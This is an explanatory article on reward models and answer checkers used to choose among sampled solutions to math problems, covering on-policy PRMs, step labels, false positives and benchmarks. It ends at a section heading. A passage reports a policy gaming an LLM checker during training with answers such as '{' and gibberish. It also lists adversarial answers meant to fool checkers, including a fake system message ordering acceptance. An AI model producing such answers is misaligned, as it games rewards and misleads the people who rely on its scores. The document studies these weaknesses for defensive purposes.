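# Reward models trained on a policy's own samples, and choosing among sampled answers to mathematical problems

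## Sampling many solutions and picking one

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may write two different solutions to the same mathematical problem, with different answers. This randomness makes repeated attempts useful. If a model solves a given problem one time in ten, twenty independent attempts have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one correct solution, but it is hard to identify a correct one among the twenty.

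Researchers training a model can easily find a correct solution among the samples because they use problems whose answers they already know. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a check against the true answer is "of course not available upon deployment", when people bring new problems. One can instead choose a solution by counting how often each answer turns up, training a second model to judge the solutions, or doing both. How well the trained judge works depends partly on whose solutions it learned from.

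### One problem, six solutions

In a problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. Brad therefore gets 20 dollars and Jeff gets 80. The paper includes several attempts at the problem by models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One attempt set up the right equation, 5x = 100, but then wrote x = 25 and gave Jeff 100 dollars. Another gave Brad the whole 100 dollars and therefore gave Jeff 400.

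The model that writes the solutions is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, though some papers call it the "generator". A *sample* is one complete solution, ending in a final answer, that the policy generates at random, and N is the number of samples per problem. Suppose a policy writes six samples for the Jeff and Brad problem, and a second model gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The mix of answers and the scores are invented.

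| Sample | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 400 | 0.95 |

A *majority vote* chooses the most common final answer, which is 100. *Best-of-N* chooses the single sample with the highest score, which gives 400. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and chooses the answer with the largest sum, which is 80, with 1.70 against 0.95 for 400 and 0.90 for 100. The numbers were chosen to make the rules disagree. If the score of sample 6 were 0.5, best-of-N would also choose the correct answer, 80. But choosing 400 is a realistic error. When Cobbe and colleagues had a judge with 6 billion parameters rank candidate solutions to this same problem, a solution ending in 400 ranked first. Their 175-billion-parameter judge ranked a correct solution first.

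*Coverage*, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. The Jeff and Brad problem counts as covered, since two of its six samples are correct. No rule that picks one of the samples can have an accuracy higher than coverage. The gap between the two is the share of problems for which the rule picks a wrong sample even though a correct one was available.

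### Two different things called a verifier

An *answer checker* is a program or model that compares a sample's final answer with a known reference answer. Given the reference answer 80, it accepts samples 1 and 2 and rejects the rest. A *reward model* is a trained model that scores a solution without the reference answer. Papers call both "verifiers", which causes confusion. The verifiers in the title of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues are reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models are often called verifier models, then uses "verifiable reward mechanism" for rule-based checkers. Its formal definition even lets a reward model take the reference answer as an optional input. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes more usefully between a learned verifier, which predicts, and a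 programmatic check, which tests a fixed condition.

An answer checker is usually right about the final answer, but it doesn't check the steps leading to it. A reward model can be wrong about any part of a solution, including the final answer. In a typical experiment, the reward model chooses a sample and the answer checker then grades it, but the grade is not passed back to the reward model.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two main kinds of reward model. An *outcome reward model* takes a problem and a whole solution and outputs one number, the probability that the solution's final answer is correct. A *process reward model*, or PRM, estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. For the attempt that went from 5x = 100 to x = 25, a good outcome reward model gives one low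 score, while a good PRM scores the equation high and the faulty division low, which shows where the mistake is. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, one has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number, for instance by multiplying them or by taking the lowest.

A PRM needs labels for steps, which usually come either from people reading the solutions or from a program that produces *Monte Carlo step labels*, a method that *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. The program cuts the solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times from there, and labels the step with the fraction of those continuations that reach the correct final answer. For example, the step 5x = 100 gets the label 7/8 if seven of eight continuations reach the correct answer, 80, while the mistaken step x = 25 gets 1/8 if only one of eight recovers. The label therefore depends on the model as well as the step,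 since a model better at noticing mistakes would recover more often.

A *false positive* is a wrong or unsound solution that a checker or reward model accepts. For example, an answer checker will accept a solution to the Jeff and Brad problem that reaches the correct answer, 80, by subtracting 4 × 5 = 20 from 100 for no reason. Sample 6 in the table is a false positive of the reward model.

False positives limit how much extra samples can improve accuracy. Suppose 20% of a policy's samples for a problem are correct, and a reward model accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 18% of all samples are correct and accepted, while 4% are wrong and accepted, so a random pick from the accepted samples is right 18 times in 22, or about 82% of the time. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten produces more accepted samples but doesn't change the proportion that are correct.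 This 82% is the *precision ceiling*, the accuracy that selection approaches as the number of samples grows.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in measured reward without a matching rise in correctness. It can happen during selection, when increasing the number of samples N yields higher-scoring solutions that are no more likely to be correct. It can also happen during training, when the policy learns to write the kinds of solutions that the reward model overrates.

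### On-policy and offline

The 90% and 5% in the last calculation are for a reward model scoring one particular policy's solutions, and both may change if it scores another policy's. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from reinforcement learning for this distinction. A PRM is *on-policy* if it was trained on solutions by the same policy whose solutions it now scores, and *offline* if it was trained on a different policy's. The paper's example of an on-policy PRM is the one that Snell and colleagues trained on solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and then used to choose among PaLM 2's solutions. The same distinction applies to outcome reward models.

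Whether a reward model is offline for a given policy depends on which model wrote its training solutions, not on which network it started from. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, one of the open reward models tested by Liu and colleagues, is a further-trained copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it learned from solutions by a different model, deepseek-math-7b-instruct. It is therefore offline when it scores solutions from that same Llama model.

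An on-policy reward model also becomes offline, by definition, as soon as the policy is updated, though a small update presumably does little harm. Suppose the old policy's typical mistake is bad division, such as 100/5 = 25, and the reward model learns from thousands of labelled solutions to score such mistakes low. Further training then eliminates the division errors, and most of the policy's remaining wrong solutions misread the problem but compute correctly from there. The reward model is now scoring solutions unlike those it was trained on.

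Liu and colleagues hold that on-policy PRMs give more accurate rewards than offline PRMs. They say people often use offline PRMs anyway because training a new PRM for every policy is expensive.

### Ranking, voting, scoring steps

Ranking many sampled solutions to mathematical problems goes back to 2021. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on school problems, had them write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model on these labels, which in most experiments started as a copy of the first. At test time they drew 100 new samples per problem and returned the one with the highest score. This would now be called an on-policy outcome reward model with best-of-100. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter policy slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, although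 accuracy began to fall when they ranked more than 400 samples. They credit Shen and others with developing a similar method at the same time, which trained one model both to write solutions and to rank them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did away with the judge. They sampled 40 solutions and took the majority vote, which they call self-consistency. Written out, the rule chooses the answer a that maximises

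Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i and the term is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis behind it is that correct lines of reasoning, however different, agree on the final answer more than mistaken ones do. On grade-school problems the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The baseline was a single solution written by always taking the most probable next token. GPT-3 with a trained judge had reached 55% on the same problems, but the policies differ so much that this says little about voting against judging.

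In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, practically the same as the plain vote. The probabilities were all close together and, at least in this model, hardly separated right solutions from wrong ones. Information about correctness had to come from somewhere else, which is why a trained judge remained interesting.

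Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared process reward models (PRMs), which are trained on labels for each step of a solution, with outcome reward models, which are trained on whether the final answer is correct. Uesato and others had compared the two on grade-school problems the year before and found similar final performance. Lightman's team at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4, and the team released the labels as PRM800K. With 1,860 samples per problem, best-of-N with the PRM solved 78.2% of the test problems, against 72.4% with an outcome reward model and 69.6% for the majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them may not be due only to the type of label. In a smaller experiment, the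 team trained both kinds on identical samples, using the large PRM instead of people to supply the labels, and the process reward model still performed much better.

### The benchmarks and their age

Three sets of problems recur in this research. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper, contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The problem about Jeff and Brad is typical. The problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve.

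*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each reference solution puts its final answer in a marked box, so a program can extract it and compare it with a model's answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. MATH-500 comes from the work on step labels, in which Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500, chosen at random. Later papers kept using those 500.

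The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems to be solved in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the UK Government's *AIME 2026* page. Two papers a year make a set of 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and small differences in AIME scores are not very reliable.

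The strongest models now score close to the maximum on all three benchmarks. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on MATH that scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH by December 2024, and that xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME problems. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark". *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) reports that frontier models saturate the easier final-answer competitions, and that the best of them, GPT-5.5, scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs.

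Most experiments on choosing among samples used policies much weaker than frontier models. Liu and colleagues used open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Even so, on 76.2% of MATH-500 problems, more than 80% of the largest Qwen model's individual samples are correct. Choosing matters only on problems that a policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For small models, MATH-500 has enough of these problems to show how a vote or a reward model works and how it fails. For a frontier model, only much harder problems are of this kind, and the percentages from MATH-500 do not apply to them.

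## Labelling samples by their final answer, and what the label misses

A reward model learns from labelled samples, and the easiest way to label a sample is to check only its final answer, as Cobbe and colleagues did. A program finds the answer in the sample, rewrites it in a standard form, compares it with the reference answer, and marks the whole sample right or wrong. If a solution to the Jeff and Brad problem ends with "Jeff gets 80.00 dollars", the program extracts the number, drops the zeros after the decimal point, and matches the result to the reference answer, 80. The same label is often the reward in reinforcement learning, and it is the grade in most experiments on voting and best-of-N. A wrong label can therefore make a reward model worse during training and then keep researchers from noticing the problem when they test it.

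Labelling samples by their final answer requires problems with a short, definite answer. Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, includes some whose answer is a description, such as all positive integers whose prime factors leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) leaves these out because a program can't score them. It also leaves out the proof problems in OlympiadBench, a similar collection, because they have no final answer. Reported accuracy on olympiad problems may therefore cover only the ones that are easy to mark.

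Even on those problems, the checker can misjudge the answer, or the answer can be right and the reasoning unsound.

### Right answers in an unexpected form

A rule-based checker is a program that uses hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are the same. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The simplest, from the training library VERL, mostly compares strings of characters. The other two, one from Alibaba's Qwen team and one from Hugging Face, also interpret mathematical notation.

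The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four collections used for reinforcement learning and gathered 8,000 solutions from several models. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each final answer matched the reference. To check GPT-4o, two people independently judged 1,000 examples, and they agreed with it almost every time (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.93).

When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct about 99% of the time or more (the checker's *precision*). Its *recall*, the share of correct answers that it accepted, was lower. The table gives the recall on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers.

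| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues give for rule-based checkers is for VERL alone. The other two checkers average 92% and 93%, so a project can avoid about half of the cases where VERL marks a correct answer wrong by using either of them instead.

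The remaining errors are harder to remove. One problem asked at how many interior points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, the same expression written out. In another problem, the reference answer was an angle of π/4 and the model answered 45°. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but a rule that treats π/4 and 45° as equal is safe only when the answer is an angle.

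Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because strong models solve complex problems that weaker models can't, and the rules often misjudge the answers to these problems. The labels used to train an on-policy reward model may therefore get worse as the policy gets better. The rules did much worse outside mathematics, on a collection of science questions where the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

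False rejections mostly affect correct solutions with unusual notation, so a reward model trained on these labels could learn to score that notation low instead of learning to recognise mistakes.

### Language models as answer checkers

A language model can also judge whether a sample's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by applying the rules to every answer first and giving the model only the answers that the rules rejected. With General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned for checking answers, recall on Skywork-OR1 rose from 88% to 98%, while precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%.

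The combination also helped in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes solutions, the checker labels them, and training makes accepted solutions more likely. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepscaleR. With the Hugging Face rules alone, the model's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0%. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a second checker, without training it further for checking, raised that score to 57.3%.

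Fine-tuning this second checker on about 20,000 examples of correct checking raised its precision on answers that the rules had rejected from 68% to 73%, and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's judgements of the same solutions showed no such improvement and later fell steeply. The policy had started to give a single symbol such as "{", or a long string of random characters, as its answer, and the checker accepted these. For the problem 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, whose reference answer was 0.3, the checker interpreted "{" as a set whose only element is 0.3, treated that set as equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer.

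The policy's best score in this run was 55.6%, barely higher than with rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, the fine-tuned checker lowered the best score to 55.5%, from 58.7% with the rules. Applying the rules first doesn't prevent this, because answers they reject, such as "{", still go to the checker.

To see how common the weakness is, Huang and colleagues took 471 problems from DeepscaleR and wrote 13 types of adversarial answer. Some were empty symbols or gibberish. Others were the word "correct" repeated twenty times, a claim that the answer is right because of certain mathematical principles, or a fake system message with an instruction to accept the answer. They tried one randomly chosen answer of each type on every problem. None of these answers is correct, so a checker should reject them all. The table gives the share that some of the checkers accepted.

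| Checker | Average of the 13 types | Worst type |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned for checking | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| General-Verifier | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Larger models were usually harder to fool, but not always. The mathematical Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted ten times as many adversarial answers as the general one of the same size. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tested checkers with short, empty responses, also found no steady improvement with size. The smallest model in that study, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest of these responses but also agreed least with GPT-4o. A low rate of false acceptances doesn't by itself show that a checker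 is good, since one that rejected everything would have a rate of zero.

Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek's small model accepted 12.3% of the adversarial answers, including nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the policy never exploited this during reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover how. If they are right, a training run without reward hacking is poor evidence that the checker is safe, because a stronger policy might exploit it.

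The longer prompt, and not just fine-tuning, may also have made the other version worse. Huang and colleagues included the question in the fine-tuned checker's prompt, but in their accuracy tests gave the ordinary models only the two answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that leaving out the question lowers false acceptances in mathematics, and recommends doing so.

The most promising defence in these experiments is a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The xVerify models do this, whereas the other models in the table write some reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that an adversarial answer can steer written reasoning, and that training on bare verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. Consistent with this, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* finds that asking a checker to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of its verdicts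 can increase false acceptances.

When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B-Ia in reinforcement learning, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's (on a scale from 0 to 1) throughout training. The policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 20.4% with the earlier combination and 15.3% with rules alone. This was a single run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, so it doesn't show that xVerify would stay reliable with a much stronger one. xVerify-3B-Ia is also a little stricter than General-Verifier: it accepted 78% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, while General-Verifier accepted 86%.

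### Right answers from unsound solutions

A perfect answer checker would still accept a solution that makes two mistakes that cancel out. Finding out how often this happens requires reading the solutions.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team looked for wrong steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. They drew eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly picked some of those with correct final answers, and had people check every step. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution, provides a second count. Its annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers from GSM8K and 500 from each of the other benchmarks. The table gives the share of these solutions that contained a wrong step.

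| Benchmark | Zhang and colleagues | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4% | 51.8% |

The two counts come from different sets of solutions, but both rise steeply as the problems get harder. A solution with the right final answer is usually sound on school problems, but only about half the time on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH.

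Such errors also affect Monte Carlo step labels, since a continuation that reaches the right answer by luck counts in favour of the step.

Drawing more samples doesn't eliminate solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models to problems from MATH-500, Omni-MATH and AIME. The researchers selected solutions with reward models, using best-of-N, weighted votes and step-by-step search. Accuracy usually rose with the number of samples, whether they counted every right answer or only sound solutions, but the gap between the two counts didn't close.

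The type of model mattered more than its size. On AIME problems, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached its right answers through flawed reasoning more often than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a far smaller model specialised in mathematics. In one solution, a model assumed three values of an unknown function and computed the answer from them. In another, a model gave the sum of the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1 as about 3.318, but the correct value is about 3.847.

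The size of these numbers depends on what counts as a flaw. Wang and colleagues include "jumps in reasoning", where a solution skips essential steps and goes straight to the answer, and say these partly explain Llama's high rate. A jump leaves the answer unsupported, but it isn't a false statement, and a teacher might give such a solution partial credit. Jumps might not matter at all if the only aim is to return the right answer, but they matter more when the solution becomes training data, since a policy trained on it may learn to skip steps.

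Labelling by final answer inflates coverage the most, because one lucky sample is enough for a problem to count as covered. With Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on AIME problems, automatic marking showed coverage far above best-of-N accuracy, but the gap was much smaller after people removed the unsound solutions from both. Part of the reward model's apparent failure to find correct samples is therefore due to a shortage of sound ones.

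Process reward models also miss many of the mistakes that an answer checker misses. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven of them on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. Averaged over the four benchmarks, their 72-billion-parameter model located the mistake in 58.1% of cases and their 7-billion-parameter model in 53.9%. None of the other nine exceeded 38.2%. Researchers also have little incentive to improve on this as long as they grade reward models by the final answers the models select. Under that grading, a model that correctly gives a flawed solution a low score can do worse if the flawed solution has the right answer and the sample the model prefers has a wrong one.

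### Why a rare success deserves suspicion

If a policy fails a problem fifteen times and then gets the right answer, it may have solved the problem or guessed. Which is more likely depends on how often it solves such problems and how often its flawed solutions reach the right answer.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, write this as a formula. Let α be the solve rate, the probability that a sample is really correct, and let ε be the probability that an incorrect sample passes the check anyway. If every correct sample passes, the pass rate is

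ρ = α + (1 − α)ε,

and the share of passing samples that are false is

(1 − α)ε / ρ.

(Wang and colleagues call this share the "false positive rate", a name that Rao and colleagues use for ε. The two can be very different.)

Suppose 2% of incorrect samples pass the check (ε = 2%), and take 1,000 samples for each of two problems. On an easy problem, where 80% of samples are correct (α = 80%), all 800 correct samples pass, and so do 4 of the 200 incorrect ones. Incorrect samples therefore make up 4 of the 804 that pass, or 0.5%. On a hard problem with α = 1%, the 10 correct samples pass, along with about 20 of the 990 incorrect ones, so about two thirds of the passing samples are incorrect. The check passes the same share of incorrect samples in both cases, but the hard problem has many more incorrect samples and far fewer correct ones.

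The number of samples N doesn't appear in the formula, which is why there is a precision ceiling, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. But N does carry information about the problem. If the first success comes at the Nth attempt, the pass rate is probably somewhere near 1/N. Putting ρ = 1/N into the formula and eliminating α gives a false share of

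(N − 1)ε / (1 − ε).

With ε = 2%, this is 2% for one success in two attempts and 31% for one in sixteen. For one in fifty it is 100%, because errors alone would produce that pass rate. These figures are rough, since the true pass rate can't be estimated well from a single success.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, gave evidence of this pattern. It estimated from a manual check that 8% of right answers on MATH came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. For problems where the majority vote was wrong and exactly one of 256 samples had the right answer, the estimate was 30%. Coverage with 256 samples was 84.5% by automatic marking, but after correcting for these false successes, the researchers would claim only that it was above 68%.

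Rao and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. They grouped problems by how many samples it took to get at least one that passed the check and at least one that failed. At smaller numbers, every sample had failed. They then had human experts and two language models re-examine randomly chosen samples that had passed. The table shows the share that each judged false.

| Samples needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
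|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The share of accepted solutions that were false rises with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but more slowly than it would with a fixed ε. Even among problems that needed only two attempts, the share was 28%. With a fixed ε, it should then be at least 56% at three or four attempts, but the experts found 35%. Perhaps wrong solutions to harder problems are less likely to reach the right answer by accident, or perhaps pass rates estimated from so few samples are too crude for this comparison.

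The language models found far fewer false positives than the experts did. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found only about a quarter as many. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were also poor at spotting flawed solutions with correct answers. A team that audits its labels with such a model will probably greatly underestimate the number of false positives. All of these models are old now, and stronger ones may do better.

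Drawing few samples and discarding rare successes can reduce matches to false reference answers, but it can also leave the trained policy less accurate. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0 and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With 16 samples per problem, the policy produced a solution matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases, against 4.3% with two samples. Yet after four rounds of training, the 16-sample version scored 19.1% on average and the two-sample version only 12.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortage of training pairs, since two samples rarely include a success on a hard problem, and a policy has most to learn from hard problems.

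The paper's own method draws two samples and, if both fail, shows the policy its failed attempt and the reference answer and asks for a correction. It then removes the final answer from the corrected solution and keeps the solution only if the policy can derive the answer again from the remaining steps. With the same corrupted labels, this method scored 20.4% and matched the false answer in 4.9% of cases. The margin over drawing 16 samples is small, but the filter takes little compute and discards reasoning that doesn't lead to its own conclusion.

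### What a formal proof checker removes

A stricter way to label a solution is to have the policy write it in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check that every step follows from the previous ones. The check rejects proofs with gaps or with errors that cancel out. It also works for problems that ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. Wang and colleagues note that formal proofs avoid the false positives of ordinary written solutions, but that translating mathematical statements into a formal language remains difficult.

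The translation matters because Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement. If someone translates "Jeff gets four times as much as Brad" as "Jeff gets four dollars more than Brad", Jeff's share becomes 52 dollars, and Lean will accept a correct proof of that answer. A subtler mistake is to include assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so even wrong statements about Jeff's share then have valid proofs. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For instance, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 unless one specifies a different kind of number.

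An error in the formal statement affects every proof of it, so drawing more samples can't expose the error through disagreement between them. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. That is much less work than checking every proof by hand, but if a language model makes the comparison, its mistakes become a new source of false positives. Lean also can't check a correct solution that the policy fails to formalise. If a program labels every such failure as wrong, it again rejects correct solutions because of their form.

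## Training a reward model on the policy's own solutions

An answer checker can supply all the labels for an outcome reward model, but not the step labels for a PRM. Most research on training PRMs is therefore about how to get step labels and how far to trust them.

### Collecting the solutions

Training starts with several solutions to each problem. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 per problem, and Zhang and colleagues sampled six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems. The solutions have to differ, because a reward model learns from the contrast between right and wrong ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that fine-tuning the policy too much removes this variety. With more passes over the training problems, the accuracy of single answers kept rising, but coverage with 100 samples peaked within the first few passes and then fell, so they stopped after two.

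Once the solutions are labeled, the numbers of right and wrong ones may need balancing. If 90% of a policy's samples are correct, a reward model that gives every solution a score of 0.9 is rarely far off, but it is useless for choosing among solutions. One remedy is to keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, for each problem separately if possible. Problems whose samples are all right or all wrong teach the reward model only which problems are easy.

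Balancing changes what the scores mean. In this example, it removes eight of every nine correct solutions, so a solution with a score of 0.5 on the balanced data has nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance, of being correct among the policy's real samples. The order of the scores stays the same, so best-of-N picks the same sample, but a weighted vote may choose a different answer.

### The scoring layer and the loss

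A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from everything up to that position. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. In place of that layer, the reward model has a small network that turns the hidden state into a single score between 0 and 1.

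An outcome reward model scores a solution at its end, while a process reward model scores it at the end of each step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a special marker after each step, where the model gives its score. Each hidden state depends only on the text so far, so a single pass through the solution produces all the step scores.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write it out for both kinds of reward model. Let x be a problem together with a solution, f(x) the score, and y the label, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss of an outcome reward model on this solution is

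−[y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))],

and training minimises the average over all solutions. With natural logarithms, a correct solution adds 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. The average is lowest when the score equals the share of similar solutions that are correct, which is why one can read it as a probability.

For a PRM, let xₜ be the problem with the first t steps, and zₜ the label of step t. Let K be the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if none is wrong. The loss on one solution is

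−(1/K) Σₜ [zₜ log f(xₜ) + (1 − zₜ) log(1 − f(xₜ))], with t running from 1 to K.

In the attempt at the Jeff and Brad problem that went from 5x = 100 to x = 25, the labels are 1 and 0. The sum stops at the wrong step because it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps that build on a mistake. If the PRM scores the two steps 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is (0.11 + 0.92)/2, or about 0.51. Lowering the second score to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.11.

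Cobbe and colleagues got better results from a judge trained to predict the final label after every token than from one that gave a single score at the end. The single-score judge learned faster at first but soon overfitted. They also found that a large policy with a small judge did much better than a small policy with a large judge. They suggest that the judge may often rely on rough cues that separate one policy's right and wrong solutions. If so, part of what an on-policy reward model learns is specific to its policy.

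### Three sources of step labels

Human step labels are the most reliable, but they are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 800,000 human labels in PRM800K cover only 12,000 problems.

A language model can also label each step as right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters, for this. A model is much cheaper than human annotators, but when it misses an error, the PRM trains on a wrong step labelled as right.

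Monte Carlo completion labels the steps of a solution without anyone having to read them. Zhang and colleagues had a model finish each solution eight times from every step and tried two kinds of label. A *hard* label is 1 if any of the eight completions succeeds and 0 if all fail, and a *soft* label is the fraction that succeed. The method takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution may need 80 completions.

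### What a Monte Carlo label measures

A model's success rate from a given step can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct.

Suppose a policy is good at noticing its mistakes and recovers from a particular wrong step 20% of the time. All eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the wrong step gets the label "correct" 83% of the time. Now suppose a step is sound, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the policy finishes it correctly only 5% of the time. All eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the sound step gets the label "wrong" 66% of the time.

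One might demand more successes or draw more completions. The table shows what happens to the same two steps.

| Rule for the label "correct" | Wrong step labelled correct | Sound step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 8 succeeds | 83% | 66% |
| At least 2 of 8 succeed | 50% | 94% |
| At least 1 of 32 succeeds | 99.9% | 19% |

Each change reduces one error and increases the other. Soft labels don't help either, since the wrong step gets an average label of 0.20 and the sound one 0.05. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from one successful completion in eight to seven in eight, their PRMs became worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors. They recommend counting a step as wrong only if every completion fails.

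The labels depend on the model that writes the completions, so even labels for the current policy's solutions can be out of date if an older or weaker model completed them.

Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts future success a *value model*, and reserve "PRM" for one that judges whether the current step is correct. A value model isn't necessarily worse for choosing among samples, because the chance of reaching a right final answer is what matters if that is the only goal.

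The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues selected answers best by using only the last step's score, since the last estimate already depends on the whole solution. With human or judge labels, the product or the minimum of the step scores worked better.

### The Qwen team's comparison

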